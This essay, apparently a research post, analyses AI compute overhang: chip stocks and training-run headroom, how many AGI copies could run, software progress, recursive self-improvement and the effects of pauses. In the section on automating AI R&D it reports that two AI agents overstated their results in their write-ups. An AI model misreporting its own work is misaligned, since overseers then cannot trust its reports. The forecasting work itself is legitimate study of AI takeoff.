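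According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running. The total sold had roughly tripled during the year, and similar growth in 2026 would bring it to about 60 million.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips, owned or rented, five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The total of 6.1 million is between 38% and 51% of the chips running at the time. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain, because both companies also use chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and advertisements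 people see.

Developers use only a small part of this hardware to train the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% of that paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, models that OpenAI never released and other research. Two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent 12.3% and 22.6% on final runs.

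### How large the training runs are

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates of training compute had usually been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the difference to rapid progress in algorithms.

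*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more, and works through an example in which Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

An H100 running at 30% of its top speed performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 39,000 H100s, or 3% of the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The table shows how much larger a run could have been with more of the existing chips, using two figures for the largest actual run, 10^26 FLOP and Nesov's 3 × 10^26.

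| Chips counted at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Largest run in 100 days | Headroom over 10^26 | Headroom over 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's largest campus, in Indiana | 0.5 million | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 13 | 4 |
| All the chips Anthropic used | 1.2 million | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 31 | 10 |
| All five developers' chips | 6.1 million | 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP | 160 | 53 |
| All AI chips running in the world | 16 million | 4.1 × 10^28 FLOP | 410 | 140 |

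The lower rows are upper limits, because their chips differ in type, location and owner, and a single training run can't easily combine them. But even the first row leaves room for a developer to do a run several times larger without waiting for new hardware.

OpenAI's spending suggests similar headroom. In 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used 5% of the total, so OpenAI could have given them at most 20 times as much. Denain and Wu warn that spending is not the same as FLOP, because chips are idle more often during experiments than in a final run. But spending is probably the better measure of headroom, because a chip moved from experiments to a final run would also be idle less often.

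### Headroom has probably been growing

Leaked data suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's 2025 news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* At the A100 speed given earlier, that is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest training runs grew about 15-fold in three or four years, or 2 to 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster, 17-fold in two years.

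These rates are the reverse of those in the arrival model. If they're correct, a developer that built AGI in 2026 would have had more room to scale up than one that built it in 2023. Later arrival would then mean more headroom, as Altman's claim requires. The objection that developers had the most room at the beginning assumes that they would use it up.

The comparison is shaky because it involves two companies and an assumption about one of the models. Epoch AI mentions that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, but there is little data on closed models since early 2025. Training runs can also catch up with the available hardware quickly. Anthropic has delayed training its next large model until January 2027, and Nesov expects that run to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would reduce the headroom by a factor of five.

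It helps to split headroom, measured against all the world's AI chips, into two parts:

world's chips / largest run = (world's chips / developer's chips) × (developer's chips / largest run)

The second part seems to have grown. The first is shrinking because the leading developers are adding chips faster than the rest of the world. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and keep growing at these rates. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

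So an AGI built in 2026 could still get much more hardware by outbidding other users, but the developer of one built in 2031 might already have most of the chips. After that, developers could add hardware only as fast as the world produces chips. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its yearly investment from perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

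The headroom is measured in FLOP, and the gain in capability from using it is less certain. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 at predicting text, the skill that the first stage of training develops. But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, and GPT-4.5 scored only 137. According to Radar Digital, the difference shows how much reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success, can add without any improvement in the first stage. The tests used different settings for different models, so the exact gap doesn't mean much. Still, a developer with a hundredfold headroom might not get the progress expected from a hundredfold increase in compute by only scaling up the first stage.

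### From overhang to shortage

Early writers on overhang imagined hardware piling up while researchers looked for the right software. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that something like this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chipmakers were producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and the factories could easily switch to making AI chips. There was also a lot of digital text to train on, and most office work was already done on computers, where AI could take part in it.

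The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, an average of almost fivefold a year. The current pace is slower. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity of the chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Demand has grown faster still. Newman attributes this mainly to the spread of agents, AI systems that work through long tasks with little supervision. A single request can keep an agent busy for hours, and a software engineer running several at once can use more tokens in a day than a casual chatbot user does in a year. Anthropic and other companies have tightened their usage limits or started charging by use. The rental price of the H100, a four-year-old chip, had been falling as newer chips came out, but then began to rise steeply. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of using a chip rose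 by about 30% across the market in the first months of 2026.

More factories will help only slowly. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. The memory shortage that Newman warns of has already made laptops and phones more expensive. He cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the standard computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

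If overhang means unused hardware, this is good evidence that most of it is gone. By this definition, earlier arrival of AGI means more overhang, because the industry had enormous capacity to redirect to an AGI in 2022 and may have very little in 2030.

### Do busy chips count as spare?

A shortage doesn't stop a developer from taking chips away from one job and giving them to another. The question is what it costs.

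Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's article that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed around half of them for three months to train a model with 10^27 FLOP. He said this "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI needed the chips to serve its users and run experiments. By the end of the year OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and the same training run would have taken less than a quarter of them for 100 days.

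A leading AI company could also afford the run. Denain and Wu assume that an hour on a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00, which puts the cost of a 10^27 FLOP run at $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A 30% rise in rental prices hardly changes this comparison, though a company that tried to rent a third of the world's chips at once would push prices up much further.

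Large blocks of chips can move from one AI company to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for its own models, and part of a second data centre. The price was up to $15 billion a year, which Epoch AI says may include a large premium. xAI was willing to rent the chips to a direct competitor because Anthropic had a more profitable use for them.

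Whether busy chips count as spare therefore depends on how valuable the new use is. Before AGI, a developer will usually leave its chips where they are, because taking them from customers loses revenue and taking them from experiments loses some of the knowledge it needs to make a larger run work. Once a developer has built AGI, the new system could do the work of its weaker models and much more, so the developer would have strong reason to move its chips and could outbid most other users for theirs. It makes sense to count nearly all AI chips as potentially available for a takeoff that starts at AGI, as in Altman's sentence, but not for headroom in an ordinary year.

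Some capacity is also literally idle. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that chips serving users in China run at 40% to 70% of capacity, and that only 10% to 30% of all the country's chips are working at any moment. The rest are in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully installed. These percentages come from conversations and common estimates rather than measurements, and American companies may well do better. But the percentages suggest that hardware can be scarce for buyers even while much of it is idle.

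### How long the next tenfold increase takes

A developer can get one large increase in compute within months by reassigning chips, but the next increase requires building new capacity. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this takes longer the larger a developer already is, and that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time (the time between planning a new model and releasing it). The table lists what delays a developer at each level of investment.

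| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

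Investors don't know whether a thousandfold increase in compute would be worth the money, so they don't pay for it all at once. A cautious investor pays for ten times as much compute, waits to see how much the resulting model earns, and then decides about the next tenfold increase. As lead times grow, each decision comes later. Epoch AI estimated that at 2025 growth rates, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and that longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

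The size of the effect is uncertain. A later passage of the same article gives eight months for each tenfold increase, or possibly only four, rather than a year. xAI built Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when most projects of that size take one to two years. There is also little sign so far of a slowdown at the leading companies. The article assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year. Perhaps the delays will begin only when developers need new chip factories.

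If the argument is even roughly right, it supports the view that early arrival is more dangerous. A company that reaches AGI with a $3 billion cluster can get ten times as much hardware in two or three years by building a very large data centre, while one that reaches it with a $30 billion cluster has to wait four or five years because the next tenfold increase requires new chip factories. According to the article, these delays apply more to a developer's total stock of chips than to its training runs, which the developer can keep enlarging for a while by giving them a bigger share of the stock. With a share as small as 5%, it could keep doing so for some time.

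### Counting copies

The copies overhang has always looked large. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* estimates that the training cluster could run about a million copies, and argues that these could form a "collective superintelligence" by dividing up tasks as human organisations do. Davidson estimated in 2023 that if nobody has trained AGI by about 2035, there will be enough hardware to run hundreds of millions of such systems. On both accounts, the number grows the later AGI arrives, because larger training runs leave room for more copies by the square-root rule and the world's stock of chips keeps growing.

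The 2026 figures allow a rough update. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov guessed that one of Anthropic's Opus models uses about 450 billion parameters for each token, and that Anthropic trained it on about 60 tokens per parameter. By the earlier formula, this gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which fits Kaplan's figure. One copy working at 50 tokens a second needs 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP per second. With H100s at 30% of their top speed, the numbers are:

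- about 170,000 copies on 25,000 H100s, Nesov's estimate of the hardware for training
- about 8 million copies on all the chips Anthropic used at the end of 2025
- about 100 million copies on all the AI chips running in the world at that time

If the world's stock reaches 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, the last number rises to 400 million. An AGI that needed no more hardware than Opus would then reach Davidson's hundreds of millions about nine years early. The training cluster is also now a small part of a developer's hardware. The 2024 post counted only the chips used for training, and doing the same for Opus would miss 98% of Anthropic's hardware.

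But these numbers count only arithmetic. The strongest objection to the 2024 post, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, came from a commenter who argued that memory is what limits a running model. Many copies of a model on the same chips can share one set of parameters in memory, but each copy also needs its own working memory, called the KV cache, to store intermediate results for every token of its current task. Copies can share these results only if they are working from the same text.

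The commenter's example is a model with 100 trillion parameters, about the size of the brain by some estimates. At one byte per parameter, it fills 100 terabytes. If each copy's working memory takes just 1% as much, a million copies need a million terabytes. An H100 holds 0.08 terabytes, so that would take more than 10 million chips, or most of those running in the world at the end of 2025. The post's own estimate is about 20,000 chips.

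Another commenter replied that the real penalty is much smaller. AI companies charged three to five times as much for the tokens a model writes as for the tokens it reads, which suggests that writing is only a few times less efficient. The first commenter answered that these prices are averages over many short requests, which need hardly any working memory, unlike long tasks. With a leading model of the time, a request that filled the working memory and produced a few minutes of thought cost about $1.25 for reading and $0.03 for writing.

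By 2026, long tasks have become normal. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a hardware test based on real work by coding agents. An agent may take up to 200 turns on one task and accumulate a history of more than 100,000 tokens. Systems no longer have to reprocess the whole history at every turn, because they keep earlier results in the KV cache. This avoids most of the repeated arithmetic that made long tasks so compute-intensive in 2024, but the cache takes up memory for as long as the task lasts. If each agent's working memory filled one H100, Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could have run 1.2 million agents rather than 8 million.

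Agents also make it less clear what counts as a copy. A difficult job may need several agents working in parallel, so matching one expert could take ten copies or a hundred. The 2024 post mentions a hopeful version of this, in which a group of weaker models together reaches the level of an AGI. People would then have AGI earlier, each AGI would need more hardware, and the overhang at the critical moment would be smaller. The growing use of agents is a step in this direction and favours Altman's claim, at least while such groups remain expensive to run.

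On the other hand, chip designers have responded to the demand. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the finding, the measure is an estimate of how many requests a chip can handle at once if each has a history of 262,000 tokens in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result therefore depends on memory size, memory speed and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 can do the work of eight H200s, which are improved H100s.

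These capacities are calculated, and in a test with a real model, the GB300 achieved about half of what the calculation predicted. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, since Nvidia's next generation of chips should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only 2.2.

In the arrival model, later arrival means more copies of an AGI can run on all available hardware only if the hardware stock more than doubles each year. Growth of 2.6-fold a year meets this condition by a modest margin, and 4.6-fold growth meets it easily. Agents' heavy hardware needs reduce the number of copies at any given date, but later arrival will still mean more copies unless each agent's needs start to grow as fast as the hardware stock.

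It is less certain how much a larger number of copies would matter. One commenter on the 2024 post noted that the world already has 8 billion human minds, so a few million AGIs would not obviously outcompete them. Another replied that identical copies have a huge advantage, because whatever one learns can be sent to all the others as a small update. A third doubted that this would work once copies specialised, since training a model for one task tends to make it slightly worse at others. The reply was that copies can send their few difficult cases to a central cluster, which trains on them and sends every copy the improved model. Developers already train single models across many thousands of chips by sharing updates in a similar way, so the optimists are probably right. If so, a few million copies could learn together far faster than the same number of people, even if they were no cleverer.

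## Whether software improves steadily or in jumps

What millions of copies could achieve together depends on how many better methods they have left to find, and that number depends on how software improves before AGI arrives.

If AGI depends on a single insight, chips accumulate until someone has it, as Altman's claim requires. If software instead improves a little every month and developers use each improvement immediately, very little overhang builds up, however long the wait. Researchers may also need large computers to test ideas and find better methods. More hardware would then lead to better software too, and the efficiency gap need not grow during a longer wait.

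### How fast software improves

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute required for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Its first step is to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI) on one scale. Each model gets a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, and a model should get 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. This makes it possible to compare models from different years that never took the same tests. The second step relates capability to training compute:

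capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models at several sizes with the same methods, so comparing models within a generation gives a value for k. That value averages 0.168 over three generations. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore cut the compute needed for a fixed capability each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

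Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the estimated factor a lot. The factor is about four using only the Llama 2 models and about 20 using only the Llama 3.1 models. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50.

Anson Ho, who worked on that estimate, gives a higher one in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year if the later stages of training count too, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher figure, but it measures how quickly developers learn to match existing capabilities with less compute. That should be easier than reaching them first, since a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one.

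The arrival model assumed threefold software progress. With tenfold progress, AGI in the hard world arrives after 3.7 years instead of 5.6, and the training run is about a twelfth of the size. The training cluster can run fewer copies, and with a fixed floor the efficiency gap is also about a twelfth as large.

A yearly average can hide sudden changes, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also looks for them. It finds that the capabilities of leading models began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models. The method isn't very reliable, since it detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. Even if the change was real, capabilities rose faster for more than a year rather than jumping all at once, so it didn't suddenly leave everyone with far more hardware than they needed.

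### One jump can look like a steady trend

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which inventions had made AI training more efficient. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the transformer design itself, made training only 7.9 times more efficient than with the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. An earlier study had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

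They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, reaching 29-fold at the largest scale they tested and, by extrapolation, about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. DeepMind's rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter also saves more compute in larger runs. Extrapolated to 2023, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that the study could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude. Those gains total 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

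So a single invention can look like a steady stream of inventions. If each year's models use the same transformer design but more compute, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to the previous year's transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise concludes from the study that the apparent progress would have been far smaller without the growth in compute.

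This makes a late insight more dangerous than in the arrival model, where an insight reduced the compute requirement to the same level no matter when researchers found it. If the transformer's advantage was 77-fold in 2017 and grew by 63% a year, it was about 1,400-fold by 2023. Researchers who discovered the transformer only in 2023 would have gained the whole 1,400-fold advantage at once and had six more years' worth of chips to use it on.

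But researchers might not have missed the transformer for that long. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an invention can look unimpressive in small experiments, so people may have to use a lot of compute before they recognise its value. More hardware then makes the discovery more likely, and a world with huge computers and no transformer becomes less plausible. The insight overhang is largest for ideas that researchers could have tested with little compute but didn't think of.

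The study's numbers are also uncertain, because its largest models had under 30 million parameters and the extrapolation to 2023 covers several orders of magnitude. Researchers have also put much less effort into scaling up LSTMs than transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the one in the experiments.

The study also includes no experiments on training data, which may be its most important omission. Ho points out in his Epoch AI essay that tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain that, but better data could explain part of it. In an early example of training a small model on a larger one's output, the small model kept 97% of the larger one's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. Ho adds that capabilities rose during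 the previous year without much growth in training compute. This fits Kaplan's later disclosure and is hard to explain with inventions that only help at larger scale.

Improvements in data come mostly from thousands of people writing, filtering and checking examples, which developers use in their next model. This is close to steady progress, in which little overhang builds up. The past decade of language models therefore seems to contain one very large jump, followed by years in which developers got more out of it by adding compute and better data. This history gives some support to the idea that AGI could depend on a single missing insight, but not much to the idea that all other progress would stop until someone found it.

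### When better software needs more hardware

If researchers depend on large experiments, slower growth in hardware also slows software progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure AI's abilities by its "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that AI completes half the time. The research group METR, which devised the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

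The model has two equations:

time horizon = F(software × training compute)

rate of software improvement ∝ software^(1−β) × (experimental compute)^λ

F is any smooth function, and β and λ are positive numbers. The larger β is, the faster good ideas get harder to find. The second equation leaves out researchers, human or artificial, because the model assumes that compute for experiments is what limits progress.

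The growth rate of software eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If developers stop adding compute, software progress gradually fades. Both the time horizon and compute have grown at constant rates since 2019, which is possible in the model only if the two rates are proportional. Halving compute growth would therefore also halve growth in the time horizon.

Combining this with OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, moves the projected arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

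As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with training compute at about the same rate in both families, over roughly four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. This supports the first equation. The second equation matters more for overhang, but this comparison doesn't test it, because no research took place between the small and large models of a family.

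If the second equation is right, the arrival model changes. The table shows the results in the hard world if the largest training run grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, which halves its growth rate in orders of magnitude.

| | Original growth | Slower compute, software unaffected | Slower compute, software slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5.6 years | 7.7 years | 11.1 years |
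| Compute used to train the first AGI | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Efficiency gap, with a floor of 10^24 FLOP | 220,000 | 21,000 | 220,000 |

If software improves at the same rate regardless of hardware, slower hardware progress leads to a later AGI with a smaller efficiency gap and fewer copies on the training cluster. If software progress depends on hardware, AGI comes much later and both overhangs stay the same. Neither case supports the claim that a later AGI means more overhang. A longer timeline increases these overhangs only if something other than compute limits research.

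It is difficult to measure how strongly research depends on compute. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho cites a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments, compared with final training runs, also suggests that research depends on compute. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, as the company got more compute and more help from coding agents. It is unclear from this which of the two mattered more, but OpenAI said compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks disappear.

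### Whether AI can improve its own software

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their forecasts and so rule out the software feedback loop, in which AI speeds up its own progress without new hardware. They say their forecasts hold only until such a loop begins. If one does, an AGI could quickly close even a large efficiency gap.

There are good reasons to take the loop seriously. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, the time horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The median researcher at OpenAI would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously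 post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that one OpenAI model carried out the later stages of another's training from a fairly vague instruction.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself. In simplified form:

loop strength = return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better software

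If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a proportionally larger one, and progress accelerates even with fixed hardware and staff. If it is below 1, the loop still helps, but progress slows down without more hardware or staff.

They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and estimate the last factor at 6.5. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and the company's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% a point, below the 15% needed. The authors add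 that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is probably increasing.

The result is sensitive to how fast software improves, so the next table repeats the calculation with higher estimates of that rate, keeping growth in research inputs at threefold.

| Software progress per year | Loop strength if AI makes researchers 4 times as productive | Loop strength if AI makes researchers twice as productive |
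|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 6-fold | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The loop would already be sustaining itself if we use Ho's tenfold estimate and the engineers' own figure for productivity. With a more cautious productivity figure, it would be well short of sustaining itself at any of these rates. Research inputs may also have grown more than threefold recently, which would lower all the numbers.

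Scale-dependent inventions weaken the case for a loop further, because some of the progress that these estimates credit to research came from larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model:

capability = min(algorithm quality, training compute) × training compute

If training compute is 100 in some arbitrary unit, better algorithms help until their quality reaches 100 and capability reaches 10,000. Beyond that, they don't help without more compute. With compute of 1,000, capability can reach a million. If software works this way, an AGI can use a large efficiency gap only if it also has scale-up headroom. Ho thinks compute bottlenecks will probably prevent a runaway loop, but he still gives about a 15% chance of roughly five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. That much progress would use up most of the efficiency gaps in the arrival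 model.

### Small improvements and new inventions

The loop also depends on what kind of research AI can do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that they had not seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

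This is evidence that AI could not yet close the efficiency gap quickly, but it concerns a single invention. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because it measures the agents against a human success, and most human researchers working on the same problem would probably not have found that method either. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two other projects. Agents did the engineering, but the researchers who had originally done the work rejected the resulting papers.

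AI does better at small improvements with a clear measure of success. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones, and its case study is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People made deep contributions such as Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's connections that cut training time by 21%. More recently, contestants have credited AI systems with helping on four improvements. But shallow improvements eventually run out. For example, if two parts of a computation use the same amount of compute and AI can speed up only one, total efficiency can at most double.

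Running many copies may not solve this. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report by the economist Phil Trammell, who argues that even millions of automated researchers might be held up by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results.

If AI continues to be better at small improvements than at inventions, developers will use up many of the easy software gains before AGI arrives, as Alexander hoped, but the gains that require inventions will remain. An AGI that can do everything human researchers do could then start finding those. With plenty of scale-up headroom, it could test its ideas at larger scale and benefit from inventions that only help at that scale. With little headroom, it might have as many ideas but would have to wait for new hardware to use them fully.

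## Whether a pause stores up progress

The room an AGI has for scaling also depends on what people decide before it arrives. In autumn 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted to slow down, and governments could limit AI development by law. A common objection to pausing is that chips and ideas would pile up in the meantime, so AI would improve faster afterwards than if nobody had paused.

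### Catching up or carrying on

*Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman's 2023 post for AI Impacts, describes two simple models of what a developer does after a pause in scaling. In the catch-up model, the developer quickly returns to an underlying path of progress, reaching the point where it would have been without the pause. In the resume model, the developer starts from where it stopped and progresses at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything after it by two years. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

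Catching up is a danger only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it. The limit might end suddenly because it expires, a court finds it illegal, or the government repeals it for fear of a rival country's progress. Evasion becomes easier over time because, as chips get cheaper, more people can afford a training run of a given size. If the government raises the limit gradually, developers can use the stored-up hardware only gradually, however much there is.

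Stein-Perlman doubts full catch-up mainly because AI progress leads to more AI progress. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and talented researchers, produce useful data and help with research. A developer that stops building better models loses some of these benefits, as well as the experience it would have gained from training runs of intermediate size. Alarming new capabilities can also make people want to restrict AI, but he thinks that, on balance, progress speeds up further progress.

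AI helps with research much more now than it did when he wrote. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. If a limit had frozen the company's models two years earlier, its researchers would have worked since then without most of that help.

### How much hardware would accumulate

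Suppose a law prevents training runs from growing for two years. The largest run stays at 10^26 FLOP, and the largest run developers could quickly arrange starts at 10^28, as in the arrival model. If the attainable run keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, headroom grows from 100 to 625. If spending on chips stops growing, the same budget still buys more compute each year because chips improve. A stalled market would probably slow chip design too, so this example uses growth of 1.4-fold a year, slightly below the earlier estimate. Headroom then only doubles, to about 200.

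Without the law, actual runs would have grown 16-fold in those two years. Developers therefore need a headroom of only 16 to return to the old path, and they have 625 or 200. In this example, most of the spare hardware existed before the law, and a jump would be possible even if nobody bought another chip. The growth of the chip supply matters more if developers are already close to their limit. If their headroom started at 2, it would be 12.5 after two years if the supply kept growing and 4 if it stalled, both too little for a full return.

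It is unclear whether a pause would stall chip buying. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, several major AI stocks fell by 4% to 8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). The chief executive of the chipmaker Broadcom said the debate had not changed his long-term outlook, because demand was moving from training models to running them. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the current chip shortage supports his view in the short run. *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, a commentary from the investment firm Invesco, names better models and wider adoption as the two main sources of growing demand, and expects a real slowdown to threaten only the first.

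Spending might also slow even without a pause. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, attribute a $3 trillion fall in share prices largely to doubts about whether AI will earn enough. They cite a forecast that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion from it. If investors already have such doubts, a law that delays better models could well make them spend less, so that less hardware accumulates.

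### Five kinds of limit

People often use "pause" for policies with quite different effects. The table shows what happens in the hard world, where AGI would take 10^32 FLOP with today's methods, if each policy lasts two years and developers then resume at their old rates. In the third row, the law allows the largest run to double each year, half its usual growth. In the last row, the world's stock of chips stops growing, but developers keep enlarging their runs by using a bigger share of it.

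| Two-year policy | AGI arrives | Headroom at arrival | Copies on the training cluster | Copies on all hardware, compared with no policy | Efficiency gap, with a floor of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 years | 7 | 6 million | 1 | 220,000 |
| Fixed cap on training runs | 6.7 years | 69 | 3.2 million | 5 times | 65,000 |
| Cap that doubles each year | 6.1 years | 23 | 4.4 million | 2.3 times | 120,000 |
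| Halt to research and to growth in runs | 7.6 years | 46 | 6 million | 6 times | 220,000 |
| Halt to research on methods only | 6.4 years | 5 | 11 million | 1.2 times | 760,000 |
| Halt to growth in chips | 5.6 years | 1.2 | 6 million | 0.16 times | 220,000 |

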